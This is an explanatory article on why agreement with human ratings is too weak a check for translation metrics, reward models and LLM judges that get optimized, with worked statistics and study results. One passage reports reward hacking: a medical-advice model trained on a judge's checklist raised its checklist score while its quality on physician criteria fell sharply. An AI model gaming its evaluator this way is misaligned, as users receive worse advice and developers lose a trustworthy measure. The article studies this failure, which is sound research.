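# Why correlation with human ratings is not enough to validate metrics, reward models and LLM judges

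## How evaluators are checked against human ratings

An automatic evaluator is a program that scores the quality of a text. Researchers who build translation systems, summarizers and chatbots use evaluators because human raters are slow and expensive. They usually accept a new evaluator once its scores agree with human ratings on a fixed collection of texts. Researchers call this check meta-evaluation and most often report its result as a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (the evaluator reverses the human order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (full agreement). How useful that coefficient is depends on how people use the evaluator, and many now use it to select a model's outputs or to train the model.

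In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) checked a judge model against human experts and then used it in training. They were training a language model to predict prison terms in Chinese criminal cases. Before giving a term, the model lists sentencing factors such as the sum stolen, a confession or the victim's forgiveness. To find a judge that could reward good lists, the team had three legal experts grade the lists for 200 cases from 1 to 10, and had three candidate judge models grade the same lists. The best candidate, Qwen3-32B, correlated with the experts' combined grade at 0.587, while agreement among the experts themselves was 0.637. The team called this reasonable alignment with expert judgment. In training, the judge's score made up a fifth of the reward, and the rest depended on whether the predicted term fell in the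 right range.

Nothing went wrong in training, and after 140 steps the model reached 38.4% accuracy on one test set, against 36.2% for a version trained without the judge. But the 0.587 agreement was measured on 200 particular lists, and training pushes a model toward whatever lists the judge scores higher. Agreement on one batch of texts may not show how reliable the judge's scores are on texts that a model has learned to write for that judge. Chen and colleagues had some protection because four fifths of their reward came from a fact they could look up, which many teams don't have.

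### Metrics, reward models and judges

Metrics are the oldest kind of evaluator. Most compare an output with a reference, a version that a person wrote. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia et al., 2025) separates lexical metrics such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences the output shares with the reference, from semantic ones such as BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of meaning. Other metrics compare a translation directly with its source text, without a reference.

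A reward model is a language model that developers train on human preferences between pairs of answers. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns one number, the reward r. The usual training rule, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b at 1/(1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)). If a's reward is one point higher than b's, the probability is therefore 73%. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, only differences between rewards are meaningful, so a reward of 7 is neither good nor bad without another reward to compare it with.

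An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs, usually by following a prompt that sometimes includes a rubric. Judges and reward models overlap in practice. For example, Chen and colleagues used a judge to produce a reward.

### What human raters supply

Human raters can score each output, mark its errors, or choose the better of two outputs. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two methods, which were used in the yearly contest for translation evaluators at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. Most raters used a slider from 0 to 100, where 33 meant "flawed" and 66 meant "good". For two language pairs, raters instead marked individual errors, each of which lowered the score by roughly 1 point if minor and 5 if major. Reward models are trained on the third kind of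 rating, the choice between two outputs.

Human raters disagree with one another, and they disagree more when they score translations than when they rank them. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) measured this in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* using kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.25 for five-point fluency scores, 0.23 for scores of how much meaning the translation kept, and 0.37 for rankings of whole sentences. Noise in the ratings can therefore keep an evaluator's correlation below 1, so careful teams report the agreement among their raters alongside the correlation.

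### Four measures of agreement

Suppose raters score five translations from 1 to 5, and an evaluator scores the same five on its own scale.

| Translation | Human score | Evaluator score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 20 |
| C | 3 | 40 |
| D | 4 | 30 |
| E | 5 | 100 |

The evaluator has the order right except that it swaps C and D.

Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line. For each translation, we subtract the average human score from its human score and the average evaluator score from its evaluator score, then multiply the two differences. We add up these products and divide the total by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. Here, r is 190/√(10 × 5,000), or 0.85.

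Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a translation's two ranks and n is the number of translations. C and D each differ by one rank, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

Kendall's τ is the number of pairs the evaluator orders as the raters do, minus the number it orders the other way, divided by the total number of pairs. Five translations make ten pairs, so if the evaluator agrees with the raters on nine, τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs it orders as the raters do, here 9/10 = 0.90. Random guessing would average 0.50. Without ties, accuracy equals (τ + 1)/2, so each measure can be calculated from the other.

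Lowering the evaluator's score for E from 100 to 50 raises Pearson's r to 0.90 and leaves the other three measures unchanged. Lavie and colleagues explain that rank-based measures ignore the size of a difference, while Pearson's r takes it into account but assumes a linear relationship, and a few outliers can change it a lot. Adding 1,000 to every evaluator score changes none of the four measures.

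### Ranking systems and ranking single texts

Researchers compute these measures at two levels. At the system level, they average each translation system's scores over the whole test set and check whether the evaluator ranks the systems as people do. At the segment level, they check whether the evaluator ranks individual translations as people do.

An evaluator can do well at the system level and poorly at the segment level, or the reverse. In the 2025 contest, across the 14 language pairs with references, GPT-4.1 used as a judge shared first place at the system level but came 18th at the segment level (evaluators share a place if a significance test can't separate them). YiSi-1, a metric from 2019 that compares word representations, came fourth at the system level and first at the segment level. GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 at the system level and 0.489 at the segment level, while YiSi-1 scored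 0.791 and 0.558. The contest uses a different accuracy measure at each level, so ranks are safer to compare across levels than scores.

Averaging explains part of such gaps between system-level and text-level agreement. Random errors on individual texts cancel out over hundreds of texts, but an evaluator that consistently favors one system's style, even slightly, will overrate that system however large the test set is. Readers of a leaderboard need system-level agreement, but choosing the best of several answers to one question requires an evaluator that is right about individual texts.

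### Measuring outputs and optimizing them

When a system is optimized against an evaluator, the evaluator's biases start to shape the system's output. *Quality expectations of machine translation* (Way, 2018) gives an example. Translation edit rate counts the edits needed to turn a machine translation into the reference, and short translations tend to need fewer edits. This bias does little harm when the metric is only used for measurement, but a system tuned on it learns to write overly terse sentences.

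*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its metric-based ranking of entries in WMT's main translation contest may favor systems that generate several candidate translations and use an automatic score to choose among them. The paper says that a human ranking will replace the metric-based one.

The simplest form of optimization is best-of-n. Sample n answers to one prompt, score each with the evaluator, keep the top one and discard the rest. The model itself does not change. What changes is the distribution of answers that reach the user, and KL divergence measures by how much: it is the average, over the answers kept, of the logarithm of how much more probable selection has made each one. For best-of-n the standard formula, with natural logarithms, is

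KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Each answer has a percentile u under the evaluator, from 0 for the worst the model writes to 1 for the best. Ordinary answers are spread evenly over u. If only the best of n answers is kept, its percentile has density n·u^(n−1). Over the kept answers, the average logarithm of that density is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the total is log n − (n − 1)/n.

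For n = 16 the formula gives 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and for n = 1,000 it gives 5.91, so about 60 times as many samples produce about three times the divergence. On a geometric average, selection makes a kept answer about 6 times as probable when n = 16 and about 370 times as probable when n = 1,000. These figures are upper bounds. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the true divergence can be lower than the formula's value but never higher. If a model always gives the same answer, for instance, the divergence is zero for every n.

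In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to one prompt, and the evaluator scores them. The training algorithm compares the scores within this group and adjusts the policy's weights to make the better-scoring answers more probable and the worse ones less so. It then repeats the procedure with new prompts and the updated policy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes this setup for LLM judges and points out that the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score.

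Each training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) had 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, so the judge graded about 150,000 answers. No formula in n limits how far the policy can move from the original model, because each step starts from where the last one ended. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the policy close to the original.

### How correlation became the standard

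When BLEU was introduced in 2002, the evidence for it was a system-level Pearson correlation with human ratings. Oliva and colleagues tabulate the first evidence offered for ten well-known metrics and judges, up to 2024, and almost every entry is a correlation with human ratings. They note that the tasks, data and coefficients differ too much to rank the metrics by these figures.

The translation workshops made it routine to check metrics against human ratings. In 2007 Callison-Burch and colleagues collected over 81,000 human judgments of translations and ran eleven metrics on the same systems. They measured correlation with Spearman's ρ because it assumes less about the data than Pearson's r. For translation into English, a metric built on semantic roles had the highest correlation, 0.789, while BLEU, by then the field's default metric, came fourth at 0.671. But the metrics ranked entries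 from one company, SYSTRAN, at the top only 2% of the time, compared with 32% for human raters.

A year later, the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation's *Shared Task* (2008) invited anyone to submit a metric and promised to calculate its correlation with the human evaluation. WMT (2026) still ranks evaluators that predict quality scores by their correlation with human scores at both levels, but it also has participants build examples meant to make the evaluators fail.

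Teams outside translation run the same check on a smaller scale. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) compared an LLM judge's factuality scores with human ratings of 100 outputs. It found a Pearson correlation of 0.884 (p ≈ 10⁻³⁴) and concluded that the judge is reliable. Such a small p-value rules out a zero correlation on outputs of this kind, but it isn't evidence about other kinds. Some researchers already go beyond correlation. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports 36 judges with correlations of 0.80 or higher, then tests whether a judge agrees with individual raters about as well as those raters agree with each other.

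Reward models got their own check late. In March 2024 Nathan Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, which gives a reward model a prompt with a better and a worse answer and reports how often the better one scores higher. That is pairwise accuracy again. (Its successor, RewardBench 2, has the model pick the best of several answers.)

Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that metric researchers and reward model researchers have been working on the same problem in separate literatures. Metrics and reward models both take generated text and return a score meant to match human preference, and researchers have long used evaluators from one role in the other. BLEURT, a learned metric, came out in 2020 and was entered in WMT's metric contest that year. By 2021, researchers were testing it as a reward.

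To measure how separate the fields are, Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the works they cite for keywords such as "metric" or "reward". Citations from one field to another made up less than 10% of the total. Reward-model papers cited other reward-model work almost 40% of the time, and metric papers cited metric work 15–20% of the time. There were too few papers on LLM judges to draw a conclusion. Keyword matching is crude, and Gehrmann warns against relying on the exact percentages, but the pattern held when he used 100 or 200 papers instead.

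Gehrmann also ran a metric on a reward-model benchmark. On hard English-to-Chinese translation pairs, CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022, picked the better translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, it did so 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. These mixed results show little more than that reward-model researchers had left out a relevant baseline. Gehrmann wants the fields to share methods without merging, partly because of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

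### The argument in four premises

If metrics and reward models do the same job and pass the same kind of check, a flaw in the check affects both. The inference at issue is that an evaluator that agrees with human ratings is therefore suitable as a training target. *RubricsTree* (2026) makes a version of this inference when it calls certain criteria for health advice "particularly well-suited as a dense reward signal" because a panel of physicians strongly agreed on them. The argument against this inference has four premises, and it concludes that agreement with human ratings is too weak a standard for an evaluator that people will optimize.

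1. Agreement belongs to an evaluator together with a set of outputs. The figure of 0.587 is a fact about Qwen3-32B and 200 lists of sentencing factors, and the same judge could earn a different figure on other lists.

2. Optimization changes the outputs. Best-of-16 moves them by up to 1.84 nats, and reinforcement learning can move them much further.

3. Agreement before the change does not limit the error after it. A defender of correlation can reply that an evaluator which agrees with people for the right reasons will go on agreeing with them, so this premise needs an argument about what a correlation leaves open.

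4. The resulting losses are large enough to matter. Chen and colleagues trained on a judge and came out ahead. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the opposite for medical advice: training a small model on a judge's checklist raised its checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria that physicians had written fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An LLM judge, not clinicians, did the grading on both. Two judges that saw no checklist also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. In creative and other writing tasks, the same two judges almost always preferred the trained one.

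## Why the same evaluator gets different correlations on different outputs

Adding one system to a test can move a metric's correlation with human ratings from zero to nearly one. Suppose a metric gives five translation systems scores of 30, 31, 32, 33 and 34, and human raters give the same systems 71, 70, 72, 70 and 71. Pearson's r is exactly 0. Now add a weak system that gets 20 from the metric and 50 from the raters. The correlation becomes 208/√(130 × 363.3), or about 0.96. The weak system contributes 173 of the 208 in the numerator.

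The metric is still useless for choosing among the five good systems. We have learned only that it can identify a system that people rate about 20 points below the rest. Rank-based measures are also inflated, but less so. Kendall's τ rises from 0 to 0.33 because the weak system adds five easy pairs and the metric ranks all of them correctly.

### Outliers in a translation contest

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, looked for this effect in WMT's 2019 metrics contest, which covered 18 language pairs, typically with 10 to 15 translation systems each. Raters scored translations from 0 to 100, and a system usually received 1,500 to 2,500 ratings.

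Mathur and colleagues identified outliers by how far each system's human score was from the median human score. They divided each system's distance by 1.483 times the median of all the distances, and dropped any system with a result above 2.5. (The factor of 1.483 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations when scores follow a bell curve.) In the example above, the weak system gets 27.6, and the next highest gets 2.0. Counting standard deviations from the mean works badly, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation. By that measure, the weak system is only about 2 standard deviations below the mean.

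The rule does not use metric scores because an unusual score may be a real metric error, which the correlation should reflect.

Twelve of the 18 language pairs had at least one outlier. The table gives Pearson correlations for two of these pairs. chrF works like BLEU but counts shared characters. YiSi-2 works like YiSi-1 but compares the translation with the source text instead of a reference.

| Metric | English–German, all 22 systems | Without 2 outliers | Gujarati–English, all 11 systems | Without 1 outlier |
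|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | −0.57 | 0.82 |

BLEU's correlation with human scores is only 0.02 lower than YiSi-1's when all the English–German systems are included, but 0.11 lower when the two outliers are removed. YiSi-2 has a correlation of 0.92 across all the systems, but this comes entirely from the outliers, since its scores for the other 20 systems have no relation to the human scores.

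For Gujarati–English, removing the outlier raised the correlations, because most metrics had scored a bad system too high. Mathur and colleagues warn against reporting only the correlation without outliers, since that hides this kind of mistake. In some language pairs, such as Lithuanian–English, removing the outlier barely changed the correlations for metrics that use a reference.

The contest's organizers also found that in seven language pairs, correlations fell as they narrowed the test to the best systems, and were near zero or negative when only four systems were left. Mathur and colleagues then calculated correlations for groups of four or eight systems with neighboring ranks, moving from the worst systems to the best, and found unstable results at every level of quality. For German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its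 correlation on the top four was −1, although the two groups differed by only one system. A small group of similar systems gives an unreliable correlation whether the systems are good or bad, so these data can't show that metrics get worse as translation gets better.

### Errors in choosing between two systems

Developers mostly use a metric to decide whether one system beats another. Mathur and colleagues therefore compared metric and human verdicts on 1,362 pairs of systems, with a significance test for each verdict. In their introduction's terms, a type I error accepts an improvement that raters found insignificant or negative, and a type II error rejects one that raters found significant. (Their results section swaps the two labels.)

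BLEU made many type I and type II errors. When it showed no significant difference, raters found one in half of the pairs. When it showed a significant difference of up to 3 points, raters found none in more than half of the pairs. For BLEU differences of 3 to 5 points, raters still saw no significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs. Most published papers at the time reported gains of 1 to 2 points. A journal that wanted to avoid type I errors would have to require very large BLEU gains, and would then reject many real improvements.

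ESIM (a trained neural metric), chrF and YiSi-1 made fewer errors than BLEU. But the five metrics all shared more than half of the errors that any one of them made, so agreement between metrics is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### Restriction of range

Outliers widen the range of quality in a test. Comparing only similar systems narrows it, which lowers the correlation even if the evaluator is just as accurate as before. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Let r be the correlation on the full set, and let u be the standard deviation of the metric scores in the narrower set divided by their standard deviation in the full set. The correlation in the narrower set is then

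r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

A metric that correlates with human scores at r = 0.8 explains r² = 0.64 of their variance and leaves 0.36 unexplained. If the standard deviation of the metric's scores shrinks to 0.3 of its original value, the explained part falls to 0.64 × 0.3², or 0.058, while the unexplained part stays at 0.36. The metric now explains 0.058/0.418, or 14%, of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.37.

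An extra point on the metric still predicts the same gain in human score, and the errors are the same size. The correlation is lower because those errors are large relative to the small differences that remain between outputs.

By the same reasoning, if a metric has r = 0.8 and its errors follow a bell curve, it picks the better of two systems 97% of the time when their metric scores are two standard deviations apart. This falls to 83% when the scores are one standard deviation apart, and to 54% when they are a tenth apart.

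The formula assumes a straight-line relationship, errors of the same size throughout the range, and a narrower set chosen by metric score. Real data may not meet these assumptions. In the six-system example, the five good systems have about 0.3 of the full spread, so the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.7 among them, but the actual correlation is 0. Restriction of range explains part of the drop. The rest comes from the sixth system, an outlier that made the relationship look linear even though the other five show no linear trend.

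LLM judges have the same problem. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that adding search systems of varied quality can inflate a judge's correlation even if the judge struggles to tell the best ones apart. To correct for this, users would need to know how widely quality varies in the new outputs. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of translations of Galen's Greek, points out that they are unlikely to know this in advance.

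### ROUGE among similar summarizers

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) measures how much this matters for summarization. ROUGE-1 scores a summary by the single words it shares with a reference. In the recent papers the study surveys, new systems beat earlier ones by an average of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on a standard news dataset. The study then tests how well ROUGE-1 ranks systems that close together.

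In two collections of human ratings, ROUGE-1 agreed less with the raters when the systems being compared had similar scores. Across all pairs of systems, its Kendall's τ with the raters was 0.45 on SummEval, which has 16 systems, and 0.73 on REALSumm, which has 25. For pairs whose ROUGE-1 scores were within 0.5 points of each other, τ was 0.08 on SummEval and 0.0 on REALSumm. BERTScore's τ on SummEval also fell, from 0.77 for all pairs to 0.42 for the fifth of pairs with the closest BERTScore values.

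These estimates rest on little data. SummEval has about 24 close pairs, and a metric that ordered 13 of them correctly and 11 incorrectly would get a τ of 0.08. Deutsch and colleagues say that firm conclusions are difficult, partly because the human ratings may not separate such similar systems either. Still, a near-zero correlation on close pairs is roughly what we would expect from an imperfect metric when the range is restricted. Deutsch and colleagues recommend reporting correlations for several sizes of difference, so that a reader evaluating a 0.5-point gain can look up the relevant one.

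Comparing only the highest-rated systems can lower a metric's correlation with human ratings, but it doesn't always. When *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) kept only the systems that people rated highest, metrics no longer correlated with human ratings on some datasets, but ROUGE-2 remained highly correlated on one and several metrics' correlations rose on another. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues found in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) that metrics that score individual translations are least sensitive to differences in quality when quality is high and the alternatives for one source sentence vary little.

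### New subjects and new kinds of system

Two test sets can have the same spread of quality and still give different correlations, because they contain different kinds of text. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) cites an experiment by Ramprasad and colleagues on metrics that check whether a summary is faithful to its source. The metrics' Spearman correlations with human judgments were 0.45 to 0.59 on news and −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical text.

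Dai and colleagues suggest one reason correlations differ. Some of these metrics find names of people and places, generate questions about them, then check whether the answers from the summary match those from the source. Specialist texts call for questions about other things, and tools for finding those things may not exist.

Even the ranking of metrics can change from one dataset to another. Oliva and colleagues describe one study of news summaries in which ROUGE-1 was the weakest version of ROUGE and another study, on a different dataset, in which it was the strongest.

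Correlation also depends on the kind of system being evaluated. BLEU has hardly changed since 2002, but its correlation with human ratings of English–German and German–English translation varied from year to year between 2006 and 2016. Mathur and colleagues think its low correlations before 2013 may reflect strong systems built on hand-written rules, which tend to get low BLEU scores. Those systems later became rare, and BLEU's correlation recovered. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), adding human translations to the machine translations in the test made the metrics perform much worse.

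Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) found a similar problem in summarization. GPT-3's summaries scored much lower on automatic metrics than those of the best fine-tuned models, although people preferred GPT-3's.

An evaluator's correlation with human ratings can also depend on which qualities vary together in the test set. Ernst and colleagues (2023) studied metrics that compare summaries with references and correlate well with ratings of fluency and factual consistency on SummEval. These metrics failed to detect the damage when the researchers put every verb in its dictionary form or replaced people's names with the wrong ones. Dai and colleagues explain that human ratings of different qualities tend to rise and fall together, so a metric may appear to measure fluency when it is measuring another quality. It will then give the wrong scores to outputs that are high in one quality and low in the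 other.

### Judges that grade newer models

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges trained on one generation of models can grade outputs from the next. They divided open models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style math problems, and a newer group, which solved 42–50%. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct solution in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The labels came from known answers, so noise in human ratings could not affect the result.

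The team trained nine judges on the older models' solutions, using three base models and three training methods. All nine were less accurate on the newer models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The three base models, without any training as judges, also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, so some of the drop is not due to the judges' training data. The newer models' pairs are probably harder to judge.

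Retraining gives better evidence that the training outputs matter. These are the scores of the largest judge, trained with the two basic methods combined:

| Judge trained on | Accuracy on older models' solutions | Accuracy on newer models' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Older models' solutions | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Newer models' solutions | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Each version of the judge did better than the other on the kind of solution it had trained on, even though both tests used the same problems. If the newer solutions were only harder to judge, retraining on them would not have made the judge less accurate on the older ones.

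New problems had an even larger effect. The version trained on newer solutions scored 81.3% on fresh solutions to problems from its training set, about 10 points higher than on problems it had not been trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the drops between model generations were much smaller, at most 1.8 points.

Ordinary progress from one model generation to the next made the judges less accurate, even though none of these models had been trained to maximize the judges' scores.

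### Noisy ratings and the defense of metrics

Noise in the ratings limits the correlation that even a perfect evaluator can reach. The maximum is roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability, the share of variance in human scores that reflects real differences.

Suppose true quality has a variance of 9 across systems, and rating noise adds a variance of 1. The ratings then have a reliability of 0.9, which limits an evaluator's expected correlation with them to 0.95, the square root of the reliability. Among similar systems with 0.3 times the standard deviation in quality, the variance in quality is only 0.81 while the noise variance is still 1, so the limit falls to 0.67. Low correlations among similar systems are therefore partly due to noise in the ratings.

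Wei and Jia (2021) defend metrics in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*. They define a system's true quality as the average of infinitely many human judgments. A human study is right on average, but a small one can easily put the wrong system ahead. Metric scores are biased but vary much less from one test set to another.

For example, suppose system A is truly 1 point better than B, and single ratings have a standard deviation of 25. A human study will put A ahead about 76% of the time with 600 ratings per system, and about 99% of the time with 6,000. Now take a metric with a bias of 0.5 points in B's favor, so it puts A ahead by 0.5 points on average, with a standard error of 0.2. It ranks A higher more than 99% of the time. If the bias is 1.5 points instead, it ranks B higher more than 99% of the time.

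Wei and Jia estimated the sizes of these errors by repeatedly resampling WMT data from 2016 to 2019, which covered 1,324 pairs of systems. An estimator that always picked the truly better system would still disagree with the recorded human verdict on 4.7% of pairs. BERTScore disagreed on 10.2%, and bias accounted for 8.6 percentage points of that. After adjusting for noise, they found that BERTScore was about as accurate as a human study with 600 judgments per system.

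People also need many judgments to detect small differences. Wei and Jia calculate that reliably detecting a 1-point difference takes at least 10,000 judgments, even from a rater who always gives each translation its correct score. The systems in Mathur and colleagues' data had far fewer judgments, so some of the BLEU gains that they count as type I errors may be real improvements that the raters missed.

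With few systems, it is also hard to tell noise from bias. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human votes on nine systems. The median τ was 0.667, so 6 of the 36 pairs of systems were in the opposite order from the human votes. Every judge's τ was within the range that random errors alone could produce, so one cannot tell from the rankings whether the judges had a systematic bias.

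Using a biased metric is defensible when its bias is smaller than the difference between the systems, or favors the better one, and the alternative is a small human study. Wei and Jia found that this defense mostly fails in summarization. The best metrics misordered about 30% of the pairs of systems in SummEval, almost entirely because of bias, while a repeat of the human study would misorder about 7%. The defense also assumes that raters are right on average, which is false if they share a bias. And a bias estimated from WMT's entries applies only to systems like those entries, so a developer who trains a system to raise BERTScore would have to measure the bias again.

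## Agreement across prompts and choosing the best answer to one prompt

Some prompts get better answers than others. A model may answer almost all recipe requests well and almost all requests for legal citations badly. A judge that detects only this difference will agree with human ratings across a large collection of answers, but it can't identify the best of four recipes. Correlation can therefore mislead a team that uses the judge to select outputs, even if nobody has trained a model on its scores.

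### Prompt averages and deviations

Let S be the judge's score for answer i to prompt x, and let O be the reference score, which stands for the answer's true quality. Each score is the average for its prompt plus a deviation from that average:

S(x, i) = average S for prompt x + deviation of answer i

O(x, i) = average O for prompt x + deviation of answer i

Best-of-n compares answers to a single prompt, which all share the same prompt average, so the choice depends only on their deviations from that average. If the judge added 20 points to the score of every answer to that prompt, the same answer would still win.

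The global correlation is calculated over all answers to all prompts, so it depends on both the prompt averages and the deviations from them. The covariance of S and O is the covariance of the prompt averages plus the covariance of the deviations, so strong agreement on the averages can make the global correlation high even when agreement on the deviations is weak. The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between the deviations alone.

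In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) measured how much correlation with human ratings a metric can get from prompt averages alone. They trained a metric to predict human ratings of a translation from only the source sentence, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score.

They added this metric to the results of WMT's 2023 metrics contest. When they calculated the correlation over all Chinese–English translations at once, it ranked fourth, above both COMET, a widely used trained metric, and GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark errors. When they instead calculated a separate correlation for each source sentence and averaged the results, the source-only metric fell to joint last and GEMBA-MQM rose from seventh to joint first.

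The source-only metric does well because some sentences are harder to translate. For example, if sentences with many names tend to get worse translations, a metric that penalizes names will correlate with human ratings. Perrella and colleagues suspect that metrics trained on human ratings learn such shortcuts too. That would explain why GEMBA-MQM, which wasn't trained on human ratings, gained so much from the change.

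DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, found the same effect in WMT's 2024 data. For English–German, a source-only metric had a global correlation of 0.262, compared with 0.201 for BERTScore and 0.149 for BLEU. They also warn that averaging per-sentence correlations is noisy. For example, if all translations of a sentence are perfect except one with a trivial error, that one becomes an extreme outlier. They instead pool the score differences between translations of the same sentence and calculate one correlation from them. When every sentence has the same number of translations, this equals the within-prompt correlation defined above.

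Metrics that do take the translation as input also lose much of their correlation among translations of the same sentence. Agrawal and colleagues used English–German translations in which trained linguists had marked the errors. The Spearman correlation of XCOMET-XL, a large trained metric, was 0.705 across all translations and 0.461 among translations of the same sentence. It was 0.250 for sentences whose translations had no major errors. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 0.575 to 0.460, for a version of the trained metric MetricX on WMT's 2022 English–German data.

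In Agrawal and colleagues' data, BLEU's agreement with human ratings instead rose from 0.190 to 0.303, probably because BLEU scores vary between sentences for reasons unrelated to quality, such as how many good ways there are to phrase a sentence. Comparing translations of one sentence removes that variation.

### Top-1 accuracy and recovery rate

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures selection directly, in two ways. Top-1 accuracy is how often the answer that the judge scores highest is also the best one by the reference scores, with a random draw to settle ties. The recovery rate is the judge's share of the improvement that perfect selection would bring:

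recovery = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random)

Here Q_judge is the average reference score of the answers the judge picks, Q_random is the average for random picks, and Q_best is the average for the best answer to each prompt. A recovery of 0% means the judge does no better than chance, and 100% means it always picks the best answer or one equally good.

Suppose four answers to a prompt have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives all four the same score. The choice is then random, and the expected quality is about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for perfect selection. Top-1 accuracy is 25% and recovery is 0%.

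A judge that always picked the second-best answer would do worse than chance. It would get 0.70, for a recovery of (0.70 − 0.7425)/(0.90 − 0.7425), or −27%. Unlike top-1 accuracy, which counts every miss equally, recovery also depends on how much worse the chosen answer is than the best one.

Recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, ρ, in the simple case where the deviations in quality and in judge score both follow bell curves and there are no ties. An answer whose judge score is s standard deviations above its prompt's average is, on average, ρs standard deviations above the prompt's average in quality. Among n answers, the highest judge score and the highest quality are, on average, the same number of standard deviations above their means. Choosing by judge score therefore brings ρ times the gain of perfect selection for any n.

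### Best-of-4 on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four answers: two from Llama 3.3 70B, one from the same model with a different system prompt, and one from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The judge, GPT-5, scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

The judge's global correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but its within-prompt correlation was 0.27. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice. Its recovery was 21.0%, a little below the 27% predicted in the bell-curve case.

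Most of the variance in both sets of scores was between prompts:

| Source of variance | Judge scores | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between prompt averages | 74% | 81% |
| Differences between answers to one prompt | 26% | 19% |

Given these shares, the deviations contribute 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the global correlation. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts got good answers.

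On data like these, the global correlation does little to limit recovery, as two imaginary judges show. The first gives every answer the average reference score for its prompt. Its global correlation is √0.81, or 0.90, and its recovery is 0%. The second gets every deviation right, but its prompt averages vary as much as the true ones and are unrelated to them. Its global correlation is 0.19 and its recovery is 100%. Landesberg sketches a proof that any global correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0% to 100%.

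The reference scores are a weak point of the study. Landesberg took them from an earlier data release and does not say who or what assigned them. They probably came from GPT-5. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used Chatbot Arena prompts and the same models, and its reference scores for every answer came from GPT-5. If these are the same scores, no person rated the answers, and GPT-5 was both judge and reference. A correlation of 0.47 would be surprisingly low for a model's agreement with itself.

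The split into averages and deviations is arithmetic, so it holds for any reference scores. But the 21.0% may not reflect agreement with people. The translation results are better evidence about agreement with people because they use human ratings. Most metrics do worse within prompts there too.

### Ties in judge scores

GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about 67% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16%. When neither tied, they ranked the two answers the same way 67.6% of the time. If each tie counts as a coin flip, agreement falls to about 55%.

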